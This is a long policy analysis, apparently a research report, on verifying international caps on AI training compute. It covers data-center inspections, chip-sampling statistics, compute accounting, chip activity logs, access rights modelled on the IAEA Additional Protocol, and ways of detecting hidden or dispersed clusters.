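A compute threshold can quickly become too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A per-run cap at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high, so outsiders could easily set a cap above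 the runs they want to stop.

A counterargument is that better methods also help the developers with the most chips. If an agreement covers only the most capable models at any given time, inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites and ignore smaller ones that are catching up with last year's models. Scher and Thiergart describe a favorable case in which monitoring the 50 largest data centers would be enough, but they think inspectors will more likely have to cover many more, especially as time passes.

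The number of data centers covered depends on why governments want the cap. If the danger comes from any model above a certain level of ability, the threshold has to keep falling. Lowering it adds sites faster than it adds capacity. In the middle estimate, a drop from 25,700 H100-equivalents to 260 brings in about 1,800 more sites, which hold about 12% of the world's AI computing capacity.

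## What would inspectors do in a data center, and how long would it take?

A yearly visit to confirm that 100,000 chips are where their operator declared them might take about 20 person-days. The average nuclear fuel plant received 26 person-days of inspection in 2019. The data center figure is based mostly on assumptions about how long each task would take, because no international inspectorate has done this work. The visit also wouldn't show what the chips had run since the previous one, which inspectors would need to know to enforce a per-run cap. Finding that out would take instruments in the building, records that the operator cannot fake, or inspectors who stay on site.

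### The building and the racks

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to check a state's account of its AI chips. Inspectors would first check the data center's design, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. The declared design would give each room's function, so inspectors could look for chips in rooms that should have none and for rooms missing from the plans. Between visits, cameras, sound sensors and satellite images could reveal construction work.

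Inspectors could use a site's power draw as a rough cross-check. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 120 megawatts, or about 6 megawatts for every 5,000 chips. A hidden room with 5,000 more would raise the load by 5%, which a meter should show. But 1,000 hidden chips would add only 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could mask. AI campuses also grow quickly, so inspectors would have to repeat part of the design check whenever a new hall opened.

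Next, inspectors would probably count racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 of those chips fill about 1,390 racks. At one minute per rack, the count would take about 23 hours, or three person-days.

An operator could cheat by moving chips from a room inspectors have not yet visited to one they have finished. Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the building to examine whatever leaves. If three people count for a day while two watch the doors, the count takes five person-days. The count still cannot show that every rack is full or that the machines inside are the declared model.

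### Matching serial numbers

Inspectors would have to identify individual chips, as they identify fuel assemblies at a spent fuel pond, and for that they need a register of serial numbers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require one that lists the location, type and quantity of chips and how they are connected, updated at least every 90 days.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the inspection of a single chip. The inspector picks a serial number at random from the register, and the operator has to produce that chip. The inspector confirms the number, which shows that the operator still has the chip and has not secretly sold it. The inspector then reads any activity log stored on the chip and checks for signs of tampering with the logging.

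Operators could always claim they had just shipped out the chip an inspector asked to see. Baker suggests requiring them to keep every chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

Looking for chips chosen from the register can reveal missing chips but not undeclared ones, because those aren't on the list. To find undeclared chips, inspectors also have to choose machines on the floor and look up their numbers in the register. Baker treats these as separate types of inspection, although one team could do both in the same visit.

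### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to check every chip. Suppose a site has declared N chips and M of them are missing. A chip chosen at random is present with probability 1 − M/N, so the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − M/N) multiplied by itself n times. Inspectors who want to discover the problem with probability p need that chance to be no more than 1 − p. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the number of checks:

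*n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)*

N comes from the operator's declaration. The inspectorate chooses p and M, where M is the smallest loss it wants to be reasonably sure of catching. The rule slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it assumes an inspector might pick the same chip twice. Baker uses the same rule and multiplies the result by the number of inspections a year.

For a site with 100,000 chips and a 90% chance of detection, the rule gives these results:

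| Missing chips | Checks needed | Person-days at ten minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 25,700 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,302 | 48 |
| 10 | 23,025 | 480 |

The first row is the number of H100s that could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. Eight checks would probably reveal the loss of that many, and so would walking through the data center, because its halls would be half empty. Under a ban at 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to detect much smaller losses, since 100 H100s running at half their peak speed could reach that total in less than eight months. A lower cap therefore means longer visits as well as more sites to inspect.

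The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 10,000 chips are missing from a site with a million, 230 checks are again enough. Catching a loss of 1,000 chips at that site would take about 2,300 checks.

Some assumptions behind the table make inspection look easier than it would be. Operators who hide chips would probably remove whole servers, and an H100 server typically holds eight chips. Checking all eight would then reveal no more than checking one, so inspectors would have to open 230 different servers. The rule also assumes that a check never misses a problem. If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they check, they need about 460 checks instead of 230.

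A chip present on the day of the visit may have spent the rest of the year elsewhere. Monthly inspections would reduce this risk, but twelve rounds of 230 checks would take about 58 person-days a year.

### How long one check takes

Nobody appears to have published a measured time for inspecting an AI chip. Ten minutes is an assumption, meant to cover finding the server, opening it, reading the chip's number and looking for damage. The closest published figure is Shavit's assumption that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. IAEA inspectors average about 25 days of inspection a year, so 1,000 chips would mean 40 a day, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day, which is close to the ten minutes assumed here.

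Security screening and meetings would shorten the working day. If they left six hours for inspection, the 230 checks would take more than six person-days instead of five. Inspectors could read serial numbers through the site's own software in seconds, but the operator controls that software and could make it show whatever serial numbers are in the register.

Inspections would burden the operator mainly by leaving equipment idle, and the published figures for idle time are also assumptions. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The 230 checks would then use up 23,000 chip-days, equivalent to switching off the whole site for five and a half hours. The 2,302 checks in the stricter example would equal 2.3 days. Baker also assumes that the average nuclear energy facility loses two days of production a year to safeguards inspections, so the burden could be similar.

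The loss of computing time could be far lower. If inspectors needed to switch off only one eight-chip server for an hour per check, 230 checks would use up about 77 chip-days. But chips in a large training run work in sync, and removing one server can stall thousands of others until the operator brings in a spare. Inspectors could avoid much of the disruption by choosing servers that were idle or due for maintenance, but then the sample would not be random.

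Shavit also suggests sending the chosen servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral inspection site. Operators who do not want foreign inspectors in the building might prefer this, and it could save inspectors' time by bringing many chips to one place. But the servers would be out of use for days. A sample of 230 servers with eight chips each would contain 1,840 chips, nearly 2% of the site's total.

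### Looking for tampering

A chip in the right place may still have been altered, for example to disable a device that records its activity. Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's electronic protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. IAEA seals also work by making tampering detectable.

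Examining chips more closely requires a laboratory. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), X-ray and CT scans can reveal some physical irregularities, while more conclusive methods involve removing the packaging to inspect the chip's layers, which typically destroys the chip. These tests need special equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, so laboratories usually reserve them for small samples or suspicious parts. Inspectors could examine a couple of hundred chips on site and send a handful away for analysis, as the IAEA does with samples of nuclear material.

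Some designs avoid most of this work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes monitoring equipment that technicians could add to existing AI hardware. Inspectors would confirm that the devices were correctly wired and installed, without examining the chips in depth. This approach works only if guards and access controls prevent anyone from rewiring the devices between visits.

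### Cameras, seals and gates

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own cameras instead of relying on the operator's. Inspectors would use them to check whether anyone removed, added or modified chips, as the IAEA uses cameras to monitor nuclear fuel. If inspectors visited too rarely to notice chips leaving and coming back, the site would need cameras and controls at its entrances.

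Seals suit nuclear stores better than data centers. A container of spent fuel can stay shut for years, but technicians open servers whenever a part fails. Sealing each of 12,500 eight-chip servers would take about half as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. If technicians had to open one server in twenty each year, they would break 625 seals, and inspectors would have to account for and replace each one. Sealing 1,390 racks instead would be easier, although a rack would probably need to be opened more often than a single server.

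Inspectors would also need to track chips as they arrive, leave and wear out. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of any transfer and let inspectors watch it. They would count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. If chips last four years, a site with 100,000 replaces 25,000 a year. Inspectors could attend the destruction of old chips, as inspectors did when states destroyed missiles. Baker raises the alternative that operators store old chips until they are obsolete.

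Watching a gate around the clock takes many people. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Thirty people is more than a tenth of the inspectors the IAEA regularly deploys. Cameras could replace some inspectors at a data center, but someone would still have to review the images and open suspicious crates.

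### An estimate for one visit

Inspectors would also read the operator's inventory, purchase and shipping records, as they read a nuclear plant's accounts. The table below adds up the time needed for a yearly visit to a site with 100,000 chips. All the times are assumptions, and only those in the second and third rows come from a calculation.

| Task | Nuclear counterpart | Assumed work | Person-days |
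|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the building with its declared design | Design check | Two inspectors for two days | 4 |
| Counting racks and watching exits | Counting fuel assemblies or containers | One minute a rack, plus two people at the exits for a day | 5 |
| Matching serial numbers and looking for damage | Identifying fuel assemblies | 230 chips at ten minutes each | 5 |
| Checking cameras and a sample of rack seals | The same task | One inspector for two days | 2 |
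| Reading inventory and shipping records | Audit of accounting records | Two inspectors for two days | 4 |
| Total | | | 20 |

If inspectors aim to catch a loss of 100 chips instead of 1,000, the third row rises to 48 and the total to 63. The average enrichment plant received 72 person-days in 2019. The table leaves out the initial installation of cameras and seals, transfers, and follow-up visits. It also assumes that all 100,000 chips are in one building. A campus with eight buildings would need more time for the design check and more people at the exits.

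### Where the chips are and what they are running

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a think tank report on US export controls, distinguishes between checking where chips are, who is using them and what they are used for. Most of the work in the table only checks where chips are, which is nearly enough for a per-site cap but not for a per-run cap.

Baker finds no obvious nuclear counterpart to checking what computers are running, and no computing equivalent of the traces that uranium enrichment leaves. Wasil and colleagues therefore think inspections could detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

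Operators already collect some of the evidence inspectors would need. Cloud companies record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and maintenance, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes these records as usable today. But each company's records cover only that company, and they miss chips that an organization runs for itself. Inspectors would also rely on records written by the company they were inspecting.

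Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use such records, called compute accounting. The operator lists what its chips have done, and the inspectorate confirms as much of the list as it can, then checks whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 55 million, or 26%, if the chips average half their peak speed. The operator would therefore have to account for at least 74% of the chip-hours.

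A run of 10^24 operations needs only 0.26% of the site's chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.7% of them. Over a whole year, it would have to account for about 99.94%. Routine maintenance, failed jobs and measurement error could easily exceed the remainder. Compute accounting looks practical for a high cap at a large site, but hardly for a low cap unless instruments can verify the use of nearly every chip.

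### Logs that a visitor could read later

Shavit's design would let inspectors learn about past activity from occasional visits. Software built into each chip would copy part of the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. During training, the copy would contain part of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The chip would store a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The operator would have to keep the copy and a record of the training run that produced it, and the inspectorate would test whether the recorded run could have led to those weights.

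Shavit calculates that, for an operator with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to make about 60 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. They would need 771 for a run of about 10^25 operations and 2,980 for one of about 2.6 × 10^24. At ten minutes per inspection, that is roughly 1, 16 and 62 person-days a year.

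Going by these numbers, checking how chips are used need not take many more visits than counting them, provided every chip keeps an accurate log. Existing chips make this difficult. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and far more are in use now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop counters that securely measure a chip's operations, and another four years for enough owners to adopt them. Shavit also warns that nobody has a straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it is training a model or running something else, such as a climate simulation. Until someone finds one, operators would have to exempt some chips from logging, and inspectors would have to check those chips another way.

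### What monitoring would do to the workload

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that could sit outside the chips. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors would record the chips' power use, so that analysts could compare both with the work the operator had declared. Another approach is to rerun a sample of that work in a data center that all parties trust. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system for this kind of rerun, using network taps.

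Such devices would move much of the work from visiting inspectors to analysts and technicians. Inspectors would still have to install the equipment, check the wiring and investigate discrepancies. The trusted data center would need its own staff, and guards acceptable to all the rival governments.

Measuring power use is simpler but can still be demanding for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read the code of an approved job while recording the chips' power draw, and later check only that the draw still matched. The inspector would need to record a new baseline after each significant change to the software. If an operator updated its models every few weeks, an inspector with permission to read the code might be needed nearly as often.

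Limiting the connections between chips would take less technical judgment, because inspectors would check the physical layout rather than how the chips are used. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links outside it. Each group could still answer users' questions with an existing model, but it could not share data with the others quickly enough for a large training run. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups. Inspectors could check the network equipment and cabling, then leave cameras to record any changes. Scher and Thiergart caution that the limits could also slow permitted work with images and video, and that new training methods might get around them.

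None of this technology is ready for use against a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that rules on data center computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work on monitoring devices and a jointly checked data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a similar conclusion about the devices. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether those people will talk.

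In the meantime, inspectors would have to stay on site, or operators would have to switch chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for both. If the inspecting body could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to power them down, and inspectors or approved instruments would keep checking that they stayed off. As a precedent for keeping inspectors on site permanently, Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

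Resident inspectors lose little time to travel. Two residents, each working about 220 days a year, would provide 440 person-days, 22 times as many as the yearly visit in the table. Keeping one person on site around the clock would take about five residents. They might still not learn what the chips were running, because a server in a forbidden run looks the same from the aisle as any other. To find out, they would need access to the control room, the job records and the people who launch the jobs.

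AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* extends that reasoning with a proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Planning a large training run involves many people over several months, so inspectors might well learn of one before it began. The approach is weakest against a government that trains a model outside the known companies.

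### Harmless and dangerous uses of the same chips

Even with full access, inspectors would face a harder judgment than most of their predecessors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so finding it is largely enough to establish a violation. The same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not only whether something is present.

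Nuclear inspectors already deal with dual-use technology. Shavit notes that the same types of centrifuge can make uranium for reactors or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how operators connect them. This is a fair answer to the claim that inspection cannot cope with such technology, but it is less helpful in practice because nuclear inspectors can measure the enrichment of a sample, while no comparable test of a chip reveals what it has been used for.

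A cap on operations avoids part of the problem by replacing a judgment about danger with a number. Scher and Thiergart chose to analyze the size of training runs partly because nobody yet knows how to classify AI development as safe or dangerous. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from other work and decide whether several jobs were parts of one run, but they would not have to decide what the model was for. However, the cap would permit a small but harmful model and forbid a large harmless one. Scher and Thiergart also expect substantial danger to come from further training of existing models, or from running them, which a cap on initial training would not cover.

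Where inspectors do have to judge what a computing job is, the inspectorate needs staff who understand AI development. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could keep most of its staff on chip counts and seals and have a smaller group of specialists review records. It would also have to rewrite its procedures often, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

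Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose making continuous monitoring the main method and keeping site visits as a backup. A network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud activity, along with measurements volunteered by operators. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked wrong or a government asked. This fits past practice, as inspectorates run by international organizations have used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

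The workload would depend heavily on false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where operators were not trying to disguise their work. It also notes that no published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,000 large harmless jobs that a site might run in a year, inspectors would have to resolve 50 false alarms. At two person-days each, those would take 100 person-days, five times as much work as the yearly visit.

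## Would the Additional Protocol's access rights work for data centers?

The Additional Protocol's access rights would work fairly well for counting chips at declared sites. They would need rewriting before inspectors could use them to find out what the chips are running or to check undeclared buildings. Nuclear material is hard to move quickly and leaves traces, whereas a computing job can end in under a minute, and most evidence of it is in files the operator controls.

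### Wider declarations and a chip registry

The closest AI counterpart to the protocol's wider declarations is a registry of the owner and location of every advanced chip. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests starting one with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last holder on record would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its customers. But none of the six is Chinese, so the registry would miss chips that Huawei and other Chinese firms design and make in China.

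Reports from suppliers would make false entries easier to spot. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. If a chip designer reported a million chips for a year in which it bought enough memory for 1.2 million, analysts could ask about the difference before any inspector traveled.

The hardware inventory that Krawec describes would also list ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling systems. If a site declared 60,000 chips but had cooling for 100,000, its operator would have to explain the difference. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports.

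With a registry, the inspectorate could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, since a chip in the wrong country would take longer to answer. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent. Belfield lists this check among the features that manufacturers could build into future chips, so it would do less for the millions already in use.

The Additional Protocol's bar on systematic checking would have to be dropped, because inspectors would check a registry by drawing serial numbers at random on repeated visits. The registry would therefore need routine inspections like those under INFCIRC/153. The protocol's more selective approach would suit the supporting reports, such as those on memory sales and cooling equipment.

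### Managed access and company secrets

Managed access lets a state hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Counting chips fits this arrangement well because staff can switch off screens, escort inspectors and keep them away from storage systems, and a serial number reveals almost nothing about the model a chip is training. Baker describes nuclear precautions that data centers could copy. Host officials examine inspectors' equipment when it arrives, and some cameras record without transmitting live pictures. Under New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, a soft cover over the front end of a missile let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design.

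Governments have worried about industrial espionage since safeguards began. Japan pressed for especially strict limits on what inspectors could disclose. According to an IAEA report quoted by Baker, the agency had handled very large amounts of confidential information since 1970 without a substantiated leak. Even so, Belfield notes, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets.

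AI companies have a stronger case than nuclear plant operators for limiting inspectors' access, because a thief can run a model almost as soon as they copy its weights, whereas turning a stolen centrifuge drawing into a working machine still takes years of engineering. But inspectors can count chips without access to the weights, and an agreement could forbid them to bring any storage device into the building.

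Checking what the chips are running is harder, because the information inspectors need is close to what the company wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A swab can detect enriched uranium while revealing little else, but nobody has a test that narrow for a training run.

The usual reply is to automate the monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that would show inspectors only whether a site's activity matched the operator's declaration, without revealing the model, data or code.

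An operator might fear that the devices themselves were spying tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that badly designed verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. It recommends vetting the equipment thoroughly, limiting verification to large-scale computing (thousands of chips for several months), and requiring several parties to approve any use of the equipment to shut chips down. Baker concludes more broadly that preparation could reduce the secrecy problem to one that states managed in nuclear arms control. That seems right for counting chips, but for checking how they are used, it depends on equipment that engineers have not finished.

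A cloud company can agree to show inspectors its own racks, but it may have promised customers such as hospitals, banks or foreign governments that nobody will see their files. The inspectorate could avoid most disputes over customers' data by asking only who rents large numbers of chips and for how long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes identity checks on cloud customers, like those that banks make.

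Military users would be the hardest to accommodate. If a company rented the same halls to an AI developer and to the armed forces, the government could cite national security to keep inspectors out of all of them. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Governments would lose some flexibility, but without this separation a national security exemption could hide a forbidden training run.

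### Rented halls and company laboratories

Complementary access, the protocol's short-notice entry, depends on the state being able to get inspectors into the building. In a rented data hall, one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may be running the job. The landlord may have no key to a tenant's cage. Baker found a similar difficulty in the protocol's negotiation, where states wanted a minimum notice period partly because the officials escorting inspectors might not have access to buildings without nuclear material. For data centers, an agreement could solve this by making inspection a condition of renting space for more than a certain number of chips.

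An AI company's laboratory resembles the research sites without nuclear material that states declare under the protocol. At those sites, inspectors may examine production and shipping records to resolve a question. An AI laboratory may have few chips of its own, so inspectors would learn more there from job schedules and from the people who launch the jobs. The protocol doesn't list staff interviews among the permitted activities, so an AI version would have to add them. It would also have to limit what inspectors could see, because laboratory staff keep private messages and unrelated research on the same computers. Several governments worried during the protocol's negotiation that wide access would conflict with their constitutions, and the drafters narrowed the access rights in response.

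The right to enter an undeclared location would need the largest change. The protocol requires inspectors to take environmental samples before looking around, but dust samples don't reveal computing. A brief look inside may be enough to identify a hall full of servers. A version for AI would have to let inspectors look first and measure the building's power supply.

### How much notice would be too much

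Whether the access rights would work for counting chips depends on the size of the cap. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in about 1,390 racks, and ten crews can each disconnect and load one rack an hour. They could remove 20 racks, or about 1.4% of the chips, in two hours, 240 racks, or 17%, in 24 hours, and the whole site in a week. Two hours' notice would therefore be short enough to police a cap at 10^26 operations, but one day might be too long.

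If the cap were 10^24 operations, the 260 H100s that could reach it in 90 days would fit in 33 ordinary servers. A small crew could probably wheel those out within two hours, so exit cameras that record every departing truck would matter more than the notice period.

Notice periods are far less useful for seeing what the chips are running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but it suggests how fast an operator could interrupt a forbidden run. Two hours' notice is about 200 times as long. Even inspectors who arrived unannounced would be too late if they spent half an hour at the security gate, as they often do at nuclear plants.

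An operator could pause a prohibited training run during an inspection with little delay, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one. Stopping a 90-day run for a two-day inspection would lengthen it by about 2%. A meter on the site's power supply would record the drop, and a site whose power use fell whenever inspectors gave notice would look suspicious. But the operator could keep the load level by starting a permitted job of similar size.

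Shortening the notice cannot solve this problem, so inspectors would have to rely on evidence that remains after the job ends. An agreement could require operators to preserve job records and let inspectors collect electricity readings directly from the power company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says on-site inspection is usable today but cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. The highest level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch deception. The scheme's designers considered the top levels not yet feasible.

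### How the IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear sites

The inspectorate needs a lead on an undeclared site before access rights can help. Baker examined the four states in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), the investigation began mainly or only because of tips from national intelligence agencies.

Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about a reactor in Syria after Israel had bombed it, and then about three more suspected sites. In North Korea, inspectors followed up American tips. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with exposing Iran's first two undeclared facilities, but Baker thinks it more likely that US intelligence told the IAEA first. Iran itself disclosed a third facility, the enrichment plant at Fordow, reportedly after learning that Western agencies had discovered it.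 The exception was Iraq, where inspectors were using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the 1991 Gulf War.

Four cases is a small sample, and it cannot include sites that nobody found. Almost all involved states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they don't show how well the protocol's declarations would have worked. They do suggest that an inspectorate should plan to receive intelligence from others and not expect to find hidden sites mainly through its own visits.

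The IAEA contributed by testing the tips. A government may dismiss an accusation from a rival's spies more easily than a finding by international inspectors. Some of the testing needed no visit. For example, Syria told the agency that some material was for shielding radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

### What could reveal a hidden data center

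A hidden data center may be detectable from its cooling equipment, electricity use, chip purchases or staff. Cooling equipment and electricity use quickly become harder to detect as the cluster gets smaller. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the time each cluster would need to perform 10^24 operations at half its peak speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | What a satellite might show | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
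|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 23 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Under 8 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts. They base this on one researcher's program for classifying satellite images, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies with sharper images may do better. But the estimate assumes nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though with difficulty.

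The amount of computing that fits under the 10-megawatt limit will also grow each year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, in five years a 10-megawatt site would hold about ten times as much computing capacity as it does now.

Power companies' records could reveal sites whose load hardly changes between day and night, but these would include many innocent ones, such as telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. A cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A large site could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low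 hundreds of megawatts, about what a site with 100,000 H100s draws.

Tracking chip sales works for clusters of any size if the records are good. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world in March 2026, analysts can trace 15.7 million to a particular company using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million is enough for 39 clusters of 25,700, each able to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is an upper limit, since many of these chips probably belong to small, legitimate owners. If the registry recorded every new chip, inspectors would have to find the missing ones only once, when the agreement began.

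Hidden sites also need staff, who could reveal them. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, hardware vendors, data center operators and cooling technicians. They expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would adopt such a strict treaty only if concern about AI were widespread. This is plausible for a company in an open society but much less so for a military project in a state that punishes leaks. Smaller sites also employ fewer potential whistleblowers.

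Krawec's most practical suggestion is a database for AI that independent researchers could build without any government's consent. The IAEA already has a similar database, which gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. The AI version could include patent filings and shipping data on computing hardware. It would mostly help inspectors decide where to look more closely.

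### Small, dispersed and underwater sites

A developer could spread a training run over many small sites instead of hiding one large one. If twenty data centers shared a run of 10^26 operations, each would draw only about 2 megawatts, far less than satellites can reliably detect. Harack and colleagues design their proposals assuming that dispersing training this way will lose almost no efficiency, an assumption they describe as deliberately pessimistic.

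Using more sites would require more buildings, staff and purchases, and discovering one could lead inspectors to the others. But under a cap at 10^24 operations, a developer could do the whole run at one site with a few hundred chips. Satellites and power records would hardly help find such a site, so the inspectorate would have to depend on chip records and informants. Even with a good tip, inspectors might arrive too late. A cluster of 1,000 chips fills about 14 large racks, which trucks could remove during a 24-hour notice period, leaving an ordinary room with a strong power supply.

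The sea is a less likely hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. Existing cables could deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts needed, and seawater would cool the chips. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped training 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to chip count, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Some repairs involve unplugging a part or cleaning a fiber cable by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod.

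A state could install many spare parts and connections, at great expense. Once the underwater pods were running, heat sensors would probably miss them except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues think observers would have the best chance of detecting the pods during construction, when the state would need large pressure vessels and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay power cables. They think a state would be more likely to cheat by building underground or by disguising sites on land as industrial facilities.

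### Automatic triggers

Under several arms control treaties, an inspection of a suspected site begins only when one government formally accuses another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments tend not to accuse a state that has a great power as its patron. They propose sending inspectors automatically if data on electricity use, chip exports or cloud services show a large enough anomaly.

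This would remove a political obstacle, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the trigger level for later work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of them each year, inspectors would make 100 to 300 needless visits, compared with the 183 complementary accesses the IAEA made in 2018. A higher trigger level would mean fewer needless visits but would miss more small clusters.

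The data is another weak point. Governments and companies would supply much of it, some of it voluntarily, and a cheating state could leave out its hidden site. A rival might also submit false readings to get a competitor's building inspected. Nor would a trigger guarantee access. North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested in 1993, and it would have refused one requested by a computer program too.

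An AI agreement modeled on the Additional Protocol would have less need for automatic triggers than one modeled on the chemical weapons ban. The IAEA's own staff can ask for complementary access, so an intelligence agency can pass on a tip quietly and no government has to accuse another in public. Triggers could still prompt analysts to ask the state for an explanation before deciding on a visit.

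Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to a legal tool for exposing hidden sites. Their database of 33 arms control treaties contains ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar national surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All are in bilateral treaties. A global AI agreement with such clauses would be new, and it would make disguising a data center a violation regardless of how its chips were used.

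### Belfield's case for inspecting late

Belfield would make inspections the last of five steps. Governments would first test AI models, link their national AI safety institutes, agree on common standards and monitor compliance remotely. Inspectors would then visit only the largest clusters, where they might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

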